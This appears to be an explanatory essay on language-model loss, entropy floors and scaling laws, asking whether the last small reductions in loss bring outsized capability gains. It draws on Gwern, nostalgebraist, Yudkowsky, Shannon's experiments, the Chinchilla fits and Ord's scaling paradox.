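# Whether small late reductions in language-model loss bring disproportionately large gains in capability

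## What language-model loss measures, and the claim about its last bits

A language model is a computer program that, given the opening of a sentence, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is often a whole word or part of one, and in English averages about four characters. The probabilities add up to one. To train systems such as OpenAI's GPT series, developers first collect an enormous body of writing and run the model over it. At each point, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a little more probability. Developers call this stage pretraining.

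Pretraining lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text on average. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, train on more text and use more computing power, but each further reduction takes a larger increase in these than the one before, so the curve flattens. Some writers think that only deep knowledge and reasoning can bring the last small reductions. If so, competence may be growing fast even where the curve is almost flat and seems to show diminishing returns.

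### Surprise, counted in bits

Suppose a model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next. Its surprise at that token is −log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of 1/2 means 1 bit of surprise, 1/4 means 2 bits, 1/1,000 means about 10 bits, and certainty means none. Every doubling of p takes off exactly one bit. Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is this surprise averaged over a long text:

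L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens, and the vertical bar means "given everything before it". Some papers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Papers also differ in the unit they average over, such as characters or tokens. A loss of 1 bit per character is roughly 4 bits, or 2.8 nats, per token.

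Suppose a text reports fair coin tosses, and "the coin came up" is followed by "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A poorly trained model gives each of these words a probability of 1/4 and gives the other 1/2 to words that never occur there. Its surprise is 2 bits whichever word comes next, so its loss is 2 bits and its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2. No predictor can average a lower loss on a fair coin, so 1 bit is the entropy floor of this text. The poor model's other bit is its excess loss.

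The same split holds for any text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. That divergence is the average extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, the entropy is a property of the text, not the model, and reading more of the preceding text can lower it but never raise it.

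The floor can be calculated for coins but not for English, because nobody knows the true probabilities for English. Researchers instead train models of increasing size, fit a curve to their losses, and take the constant that the curve approaches. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls that constant the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. It treats the constant as an estimate of the entropy only under assumptions about what would happen with unlimited data and computing power. This caution is reasonable because a fitted floor can reflect something about a family of models as well as something about the data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies a different kind of network, which is trained to reproduce its own input. A big enough network of that kind could do so perfectly and ought to have no floor, yet the measured curves fitted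 much better with a constant in them, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models, measured on one set of texts with 512 bytes of context, to a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a byte is one character of plain English). Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base has the lowest loss under those settings, 0.638. If the floor is right, the model's excess loss is about 0.044 bits per byte, and about 93% of its total loss is noise that no predictor could remove.

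Loss is a plain average, so a bit saved on spelling lowers it exactly as much as a bit saved on a step of logic. A drop in loss therefore doesn't show which kind of bit a model has saved. The last-bits claim addresses this by proposing an order in which the savings come.

### Gwern Branwen's argument

The best-known version of this argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network ever trained. He argues that people constantly produce text that relies on logic, causality, history and the persistence of objects, and that a model learning to predict such text learns the easy statistical patterns early and is left with what is harder to learn. He describes the stages of this learning and gives a rough loss for each.

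| Loss, bits per character | What the model has picked up | What its output looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur | Alphanumeric gibberish |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words keep company, as "Jefferson" and "Washington" do | Related words in no sensible order |
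| About 2 | Word order and grammar, as in "was President after" | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, the manner of a genre | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| 0.7, his figure for people | Causality, common sense, logic, what other people are thinking | (No model had reached it) |

Gwern warns that the figures are illustrative. They come from his observations of small networks that predict one character at a time, whereas GPT-3 predicts tokens. He uses them to argue that the crudest lesson, that "e" is more common than "z", lowers the loss by three bits, while everything people ordinarily call understanding accounts for only the last few tenths of a bit.

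Gwern illustrates how little a real piece of understanding can change the loss with the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gendered names gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, so its loss on the pronoun is 1 bit. A model that understands them has almost no loss there. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character (Gwern says "<0.02"), yet any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Most sentences contain no such choice. If one in twenty did, a figure chosen only for illustration, the skill would reduce loss by about 0.0007 bits per character over a whole body of text.

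Errors that span longer distances add even less to the loss. A model that says someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead has made a gross mistake, yet Gwern estimates that such failures add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or less than one bit every 1,700 words or so. He attributes other failures to this same small part of the loss, such as believing that ice cream melts in a freezer, writing an essay that builds towards no conclusion, or confusing the motives of a dozen schemers at a dinner party. A model would have to avoid all these errors to predict text ideally, which leads him to his slogan, "The last bits are deepest", and to the claim that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits".

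Gwern explains why a network would learn to do arithmetic rather than memorise sums by treating a large network as a collection of smaller competing models. The models that memorise or rely on surface features learn fastest and lead at first. But a table of memorised sums cannot hold every sum in a text the size of the internet, and it grows unwieldy as it covers more. With enough data and training, the most compact way to predict arithmetic well is to do the arithmetic. Gwern also observes that the last small reductions in loss seem to make a substantial difference to the quality of a model's writing, though he presents this as his own impression.

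Gwern uses an analogy with human lives to explain why a small average improvement might matter so much. Nearly everyone picks up a mug without dropping it and walks thousands of steps without a fall. People differ in the rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put a person in jail or kill them. A small improvement in average decision quality may therefore count for far more than its size suggests, if it falls in those rare decisions. The analogy depends on that condition. Rare choices in a life matter because of their consequences, which loss does not measure. A rare token may be the turning point of a proof, but it may equally be a surname or a serial number.

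### A forerunner who drew another lesson

In support, Gwern cites *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), in which Collobert and colleagues trained some of the earlier neural networks for general language work. They compared people, who scored 1.25 bits per character in a gambling experiment, with simple models that count short runs of characters, which score 1.46. They asked whether a machine could learn English grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2-bit difference.

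Gwern quotes only the question, but the sentences after it in the original are much less encouraging. Collobert and colleagues reasoned that models able to capture so much would need high capacity, and that measuring such small differences with confidence might take prohibitively large amounts of text. They also argued that the loss "lacks dynamical range" because the most frequent phrases largely determine its value, whereas a rare but legal phrase matters as much as a common one for learning syntax. They therefore dropped the loss and trained a network to score genuine eleven-word windows from Wikipedia higher than copies with the middle word replaced. After about four weeks of training, the network's nearest neighbours for "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany. For an earlier network trained only on labelled examples, they included "persuade" and "Faw".

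Half of their worry now looks wrong. GPT-3 learned grammar and a good deal about the world from training on the ordinary loss alone. The other half still stands, because a model can gain a skill with barely any change in its average loss. If the last-bits claim is true, loss is therefore a poor way to detect the gains in capability.

### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern found his own argument "logically impeccable" but never convincing on its own, because it seemed too much like a magic trick with information theory. Other algorithms also solve intelligence in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which would need a computer larger than the universe. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't show that any real model will reach that loss.

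He lists ways in which it might not. Learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, because noise and distractions obscure them. The models might be far too small, or their design might be unable to represent abstractions at all. Or the loss might keep falling while the model merely absorbs "more and more literal data and facts". This last possibility is the most serious problem for his case, because the loss curve would look the same.

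He was persuaded by a different kind of evidence, the visible improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Even so, when he asked himself what a further cut in loss of about 30% would bring, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did. The original last-bits claim therefore covers where the remaining skills are, but not how much skill a given reduction in loss would bring.

### Four premises, and the one that fails

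The missing exchange rate is the main subject of nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. Its pseudonymous writer ran a GPT-based bot that had produced some 80,000 posts, a large share of which he had read. He wrote the piece in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed everything in it. He reconstructs the enthusiasts' case as four premises:

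1. Loss will keep falling with more computing power and data, and without new ideas.
2. It could keep falling indefinitely, all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that captured every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human capabilities. It would have to continue a textbook of advanced mathematics, for instance, or play every side in a debate among leading economists.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

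He accepts everything here except the claim about speed. Knowing where falling loss eventually leads does not show how much computing power it takes to get there. Forecasts of falling loss are important if one more tenfold increase in computing power makes a model noticeably smarter, but not if it takes a hundred such increases. He thinks the only reason to believe in the faster rate was the impression that GPT-3 was much smarter than GPT-2, which he considered poorly tested.

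One variant of his objection is particularly awkward, because it takes the last-bits claim at its word. Suppose that most of the abilities people care about do sit at the very end, in a sliver of loss just above the entropy of text, so thin that no ordinary test set could tell it from sampling noise. Then the last bits are the deepest, and nobody will reach them. The statistics bear him out on how quickly such a sliver vanishes from view. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample, so detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much text. If surprise varies from character to character by about 2 bits, and characters are treated as independent, then pinning a loss down to within 0.0001 bits takes some 400 million characters. (Comparing two models on the same text takes less.)

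In notes for a section that he never wrote, nostalgebraist uses a geometric picture from a paper by Sharma and Kaplan. The patterns in text might form a shape like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others. Models would learn the broad directions first. The thin directions might encode many of the high-level abilities, and loss might begin to fall more slowly just as models reach them. This restates the last-bits claim and adds that the late reductions in loss would be harder to achieve.

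He also disputes the idea that models learn in stages. The surprise −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, is steep when p is small and much flatter when p is close to one. Raising p from 1% to 2% saves a full bit, while raising it from 90% to 91% saves 0.016 bits. Training therefore most improves whatever the model is worst at, and spreads improvement as widely as it can. On this account, a larger model gets slightly better at everything at once, rather than finishing grammar and then moving on to logic. It makes sense for longer between failures, but the failures are as absurd as ever. His example is a GPT-3 plot summary in which the wizard Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, which is Gwern's alive-then-dead error. Gwern thinks models learn to avoid such errors only in the last bits, whereas nostalgebraist thinks the error rate falls slowly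 and never reaches zero. When he published the draft, however, he added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, showed some abilities appearing suddenly with size after all.

### Memorisation as a way down

The comments on nostalgebraist's draft centered on a small experiment reported by janus, another pseudonymous writer. In it, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the Python programming language. GPT-3 clearly had some ability to sort, but how often it sorted correctly depended on how the request was written. janus also argued that small gains per step can become large ones over many steps.

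To nostalgebraist, this flakiness suggested that the model had nothing like a sorting procedure. He thought it had stored many programming tutorials in heavily compressed form, including short lists before and after sorting, and that a kind of average over them usually came out sorted. More generally, he thought models learn real regularities such as English syntax early on, then use them to compress enormous amounts of text that they cannot otherwise follow. He compared this to running a file-compression program on a treatise in algebraic geometry, which makes the file much smaller even though the program understands no geometry.

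If he is right, models can eliminate much of their excess loss without getting better at reasoning. He conceded that at a large enough scale they would have to acquire the real abstractions or stop improving. But he thought they still had so much to absorb through compressed memory that their lack of these abstractions would go unnoticed for a long time.

Gwern and nostalgebraist agree that language models memorize first and that abstraction eventually becomes the more efficient way to lower the loss, but they disagree about when. Gwern thinks sub-models compete within the network, so the switch happens early for anything as common as arithmetic. For most things, nostalgebraist thinks the switch is far off, because there is so much text to memorize and a network of a few dozen layers is badly suited to long procedures. Experiments could in principle settle this by checking which tokens the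 late improvements fall on and whether those improvements depend on the model having seen something similar before, which can't be determined from the size of the remaining loss.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Gwern uses human performance as his reference point. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that the prediction task leaves room for improvement well beyond that level, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it was. He was responding to a common view at the time that a system trained to imitate human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

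Yudkowsky's plainest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,051 before it can assign a high probability to what follows. If the primes have a few hundred digits, no known method can do this on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, though writing the line is still easy. Predicting less artificial text can also be harder than writing it. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to predict how the experiment came out. A writer may spend days revising a page, but the model has to predict each next word in a single pass through its layers. A person makes mistakes without effort, but predicting them requires information about which mistakes that person is prone to. Yudkowsky borrows an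 idea from Ilya Sutskever, then of OpenAI, that predicting text means predicting the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human, and a commenter on the post called the comparison a type error. The commenter pointed out that human brains also predict, and that perfectly predicting the signals from one's own retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires stating a level of performance for each. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that imitating human text caps ability at the human level, and he agreed that the stronger reading was false. Another commenter objected that extremely hard examples prove little about real systems, since nothing guarantees that an architecture of feasible size, trained on feasible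 data, will ever predict that well. Gwern had already admitted this gap in his own argument.

Loss can still fall below the human level, so there may be more skill to gain there. But the prime-number example also shows that the entropy floor ignores how hard a prediction is to compute. Since 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, a text that gives the product and then the factors, smaller first, leaves no uncertainty about them, and any loss from failing to factor the number counts as excess. The same is true of text encrypted with a cipher whose key appears earlier in the document. So the very last bits above the floor are probably of this kind, predictable in theory but not in practice, and few people would call predicting them the deepest part of understanding English.

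### Hard to get, and worth having

The slogan about the last bits combines two separate claims. The first is that reductions in loss near the floor require more knowledge, more computation or a better model than earlier ones. The second is that a model that has made these reductions can do much more that people care about. Both hold in Gwern's pronoun example, where the reduction is valuable because readers have little use for a writer who loses track of who is who.

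Some information is hard to get but has little value. A large prime factor is very hard to find and almost useless for continuing ordinary prose. A forgotten footballer's date of birth takes up a model's memory and helps one user in many millions. But some of the most valuable bits were learned early and easily. According to nostalgebraist, most of the great advance over older systems was already present in the smallest of the new models, including a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had a true grasp of syntax and the nuances of style. A machine that cannot form a sentence is useless for nearly every purpose, so the bits that made sentences possible may be worth more than any that came later. The arguments from prediction support the claim about difficulty fairly well, but they provide only an analogy for the claim about value, which has to rest on measurements of what models can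 do.

A gain in capability may be "disproportionately large" for each unit of loss removed, for each fraction of the excess loss removed, or for each unit of computing power added. The four invented models below show how much these measures can differ. Their loss cannot fall below 1.6, each halving of the excess above that floor takes a hundred times the computing power, and each halving adds ten points on some test.

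| Model | Loss | Excess loss | Computing power | Test score | Points gained per unit of loss | Points gained per halving of excess | Points gained per unit of computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 40 | – | – | – |
| B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.001 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 70 | 100 | 10 | 0.00001 |

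Returns per unit of loss double at every step, as the slogan about the last bits suggests. Returns per halving of the excess loss are constant. Returns per unit of computing power fall sharply, although they are constant per hundredfold increase, which is how forecasters often count. Nothing in the table requires the late bits to be special in kind. When loss approaches a floor while test scores keep rising steadily, the gain per unit of loss must grow because each step removes less loss. A rising return per unit of loss is therefore weak evidence for depth. Gwern and nostalgebraist could both be right, since Gwern's claim is about units of loss and nostalgebraist's doubt is about computing power.

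Measuring improvement as a fraction of the excess loss above the floor is the fairest test of whether something unusual happens near it, but the result depends on where the floor is, which is uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports a loss of 0.682 bits per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base. Going from the first to the second lowers the loss by 6.5% and, with the working floor of 0.593, halves the excess. If the true floor were 0.55, the same step would remove only a third of the excess.

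## How far models are from the lowest possible loss, and what each reduction costs

The last-bits claim is about losses close to the entropy floor, so testing it requires a rough estimate of that floor. Researchers have estimated it by having people predict text and by extrapolating from the losses of trained models.

### Guessing, then betting

In 1951 Claude Shannon published an experiment in which people guessed text one character at a time, using an alphabet of 27 symbols (the letters and the space). Each subject read up to 100 characters of a passage, then guessed the next one until they got it right. Shannon recorded only how many guesses each character took. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reproduces one typical subject's results for 100 characters. The subject got 80 of them right on the first guess and 7 on the second, and never needed more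 than 14 guesses.

These counts put bounds on the entropy. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the counts alone, so the passage cannot hold more information than the counts do. If qᵣ is the share of characters that took r guesses, the upper bound is −Σ qᵣ log₂ qᵣ, or 1.24 bits per character, and the lower bound is Σ r(qᵣ − qᵣ₊₁) log₂ r, or 0.65. The bounds are far apart because a count doesn't show how sure the subject was. Someone who gets 80% right first time may have been 80% sure of every character, or may have been certain of most and guessing between equally likely candidates for the rest. The second pattern has less entropy. Shannon's overall range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

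Matt Mahoney tried to narrow this range by having a simple program play the guessing game, because he could calculate the program's actual uncertainty. With five characters of context, the game gave bounds of 1.30 and 2.32 bits, and the actual figure was 1.97, about two-thirds of the way from the lower bound to the upper. He expected the figure for natural language to be lower in its range because whole words are often predictable. Assuming it is less than 0.6 of the way up, he estimated that the entropy of English is below about 1 bit per character.

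Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject starts with one unit of money and, before each character, divides all of it among the 27 symbols. Money on the right symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. If the subject has Sₙ after n characters, the estimate in bits per character is

H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) × log₂ 27

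A subject who has put a share b of the money on the right symbol multiplies the money by 27b, and the formula reduces to the average of −log₂ b. The estimate ranges from log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for someone who always spreads the money evenly, to zero for someone who always puts all of it on the right symbol. A language model's loss is the same average surprise, so the method yields a human loss in the same units. The result was about 1.3 bits, which means the money grew roughly elevenfold with every character.

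Gwern's figure for people, 0.7 bits per character, is far below what the bettors managed, and it didn't come from an experiment. When a reader asked for its source, Gwern said he had looked at Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, a theoretical estimate of 0.8 and upper bounds of 1.3 and higher, and had rounded down. He thought such experiments underestimate people's ability because participants get little practice at the game and see only a few formal genres, without puzzles or complicated chains of cause and effect that would reward reasoning. He wouldn't have been shocked if the true figure were 0.6. The reader thought the uncertainty was so large that GPT-3 might already have been ahead of people.

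A model soon reached a loss below 0.7 on some ordinary text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.667 bits per byte on one collection of web pages and 0.647 on another. The comparison with Gwern's figure is loose, because these texts have capitals and punctuation, and they warned that some test text might have leaked into the training data. But Gwern's table associates 0.7 with human-level causality, common sense and logic, which Chinchilla didn't have.

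### People and models on the same text

A fair comparison of people and models tests both on the same text. One comparison that had circulated put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which suggested that models were still well below human performance. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to an earlier paper that had not measured human prediction. That figure came from asking people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitting a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, and extending the curve far beyond the data.

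Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 60 people read passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, guessing the most likely next token at each point and then seeing the right one. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

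Part of the gap arises because many tokens are fragments that no reader would think of as a unit. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, but their filter also excluded many rare names, and models know far more of those than people do.

Models are trained to give good probabilities, not just to name the most likely token, so the other experiment estimated people's loss. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2-small, and chose one of eleven values from 1% to 99% for how likely the first candidate was. Shlegeris and colleagues used 1,640 of these answers to estimate the probability that people gave the real token. People's estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters.

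This second result is less reliable than the first because it rests on 120 passages and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Loss also rises sharply when probabilities are badly calibrated, so the humans may have scored worse partly because they were clumsy with percentages.

GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A model also predicts better by tracking features of text that don't affect coherence, and by remembering more than any person could. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that the models' advantage may come from their wider general knowledge, and that they may still be poor at planning.

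Reaching the human level of loss does not bring human abilities. This doesn't refute the last-bits claim, because two predictors can have the same average loss but do well on different parts of the text. A model may be better than people at predicting rare surnames and worse at tracking which characters are dead, and the bits it still lacks could be ones that people find easy. But it does count against reading Gwern's table as a fixed order in which every predictor gains skills as its loss falls. People have the skills that the table puts last, and in these experiments they had a higher loss than a small model from 2019, so any fixed order would apply only to a particular kind of learner.

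### More context, less entropy

Shannon's subjects saw at most 100 characters, and he took his results to mean that the entropy levelled off at about that length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) extended his experiment to about 10,000 characters, using four language models of one to eight billion parameters in place of human subjects. At 100 characters the models' loss lay within Shannon's bounds, but on a large collection of web text it was still falling slowly at 10,000. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Of the kinds of text compared in the paper, only poetry seemed to reach a plateau.

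If loss keeps falling as the context grows, distant text must contain some information about the next character. Scheibner and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, which requires no model. In the web text, they found a small but measurable dependence between characters thousands of places apart. According to an older conjecture, entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows. The new measurements are compatible with this, although the decline is much slower than expected from the short-context data.

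Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models themselves, so they could track its loss during training. Its loss with short contexts quickly came close to the final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. This gives some support to Gwern's order of learning, since keeping a story consistent over many pages is a long-range skill. However, the slower improvement could also come from other long-range skills, such as noticing that a name has already appeared forty times and will probably appear again.

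In three of the models, the average loss also closely matched the model's own average uncertainty, which is calculated from its probabilities without using the actual next token. A near-perfect predictor would show this match, but Scheibner and colleagues point out that there are other possible explanations. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, would pass the same test without being able to tell which days will be wet.

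### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

The best-known extrapolation from trained models comes from the Chinchilla project. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses in nats per token:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited training. Both terms approach zero as N and D grow, leaving only E. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

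Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They lacked the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the points in a published chart, to an accuracy of about 0.01. The published formula fitted these points badly. One cause was the rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting procedure had stopped before reaching the best values, as the original team confirmed.

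The refit also agrees with DeepMind's two other methods. All three imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the first fit implied about 70.

The table below lists the coefficients and applies them to Chinchilla's own 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | First fit, as printed | First fit, unrounded | Refit |
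|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Excess above E | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Total loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Excess with N and D both ten times larger | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.069 |
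| Total loss with N and D both ten times larger | 1.814 | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, which can be measured directly, but they differ on how much of that loss a better model could remove. The removable loss is about a third smaller in the refit than in the first fit. The refit's estimate is itself uncertain, because the standard error on its E, the lowest possible loss, is 0.03, and two standard errors are more than a third of the removable loss.

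Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten requires a hundred times the computing power. On the first fit as printed, this halves the excess but cuts the total loss by only about 6%, or 0.12 nats. Another hundredfold increase would halve the excess again but remove only about 0.06 nats, requiring some 200 times as much computing power per nat as the first increase. On the refit, the first hundredfold increase cuts the excess slightly more, by 56%, but the total loss by only about 4%.

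At this scale the two fits contradict each other. The first predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, just below the 1.817 that, under the refit, no model can reach. A developer could resolve the contradiction by training such a model on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokenizer, but the losses of models trained on other text can't resolve it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that Chinchilla's advice on dividing computing power between model size and training data is robust. That advice can be right even if Chinchilla's estimate of E, the lowest possible loss, is wrong, because E is the same however a developer divides the computing power and so drops out of the calculation.

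At about four characters per token, the two values of E are roughly 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. The agreement is encouraging, but the conversion is rough and the estimates come from different kinds of text.

### Why the fitted floor need not be the entropy of text

A model with a limited context can never be a perfect predictor, because it has no access to the distant text that Scheibner and colleagues found to be informative. The resulting extra loss remains at every model size, so it is part of the constant E.

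The constant also depends on the mixture of text. Chinchilla's loss ranges from 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub to 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. A developer who adds more code to the mixture will probably lower the constant without making any model more capable.

Results from diffusion language models suggest that the fitted constant E also depends on the model's design. A diffusion model fills in missing tokens over several passes, while a standard model generates text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes E as the entropy of the process that generated the data, yet finds a higher E for diffusion models than for standard ones. Since that entropy doesn't depend on the model, at least one of these constants must include something else. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a diffusion model's loss is usually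 only an upper bound on the negative log of the probability it assigns to the text.

Better designs and longer contexts would still leave the limits of computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define what a predictor with limited time can hope to achieve. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

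|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is its expected surprise at the data. The winning program's expected surprise is called the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to an observer with that much time. Its length is called the epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which measures how much structure the observer can find.

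Pseudorandom generators show how far time-bounded entropy can exceed ordinary entropy. Such a generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 random bits into a million, the string's entropy is at most 256 bits, and a predictor with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a predictor with realistic time limits, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity is close to zero. Almost all of this predictor's loss is therefore in excess of the string's ordinary entropy, even though the string has no structure that the predictor could learn.

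Yudkowsky's list of primes is a small example of this. No feasible model can remove whatever loss of this kind web text contains, so a fit to real models will include it in E. The excess above a practical floor is therefore more useful for judging the last-bits claim than the excess above the true entropy.

Finzi and colleagues also give a simple estimate of epiplexity from a training run, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Early in training, a model poorly predicts much of the text that it will later predict well, and the total extra loss roughly measures how much it has learned. By this measure, a model can learn a lot while its loss curve is nearly flat. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats per token after 100 billion tokens adds about 1 billion nats to the area, because the gap to the final loss grows by 0.01 nats for every token already read. The same reduction after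 10 trillion tokens adds 100 billion nats.

If the data term in the Chinchilla formula is treated as the loss curve of one long run, the area used to measure learned structure grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where D is the amount of training text. Ten times as much text then yields about five times as much learned structure under the original fit and about four times as much under the refit, even though the loss falls only slightly.

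This gives some quantitative support to the claim that late reductions are hard to get, since each reflects more learned information than an earlier reduction of the same size. Finzi and colleagues describe the area method as a heuristic, and it usually gives larger values than their more rigorous method. They also stress that epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure helps with any given task. A huge store of minor facts could have as much epiplexity as a method of proof, which is the possibility that worried Gwern.

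### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws that led AI companies to build ever larger models show very poor returns. In OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the computing power. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the computing power required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord argues that in most fields people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement, and would worry if nothing less did.

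Ord's factor of a million applies to total loss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described it as the increase in computing power needed to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining". That description is misleading near the floor, where most of the loss is entropy. On either Chinchilla fit, no amount of computing power would halve Chinchilla's total loss. Halving its excess over the floor would take about a hundred times the computing power on the first fit, and somewhat less on the refit. The computing power needed then grows as roughly the sixth or seventh power of the improvement, which is far below the 20th power implied by Ord's factor but still steep.

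Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that computing power was growing about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed to about a third each year, which together are equivalent to about twelvefold annual growth. At that rate, the hundredfold increase needed to halve the excess over the lowest possible loss takes a little under two years, so the excess could halve about every two years for as long as companies could sustain the spending. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each step but don't change how quickly that amount rises from one step to the next.

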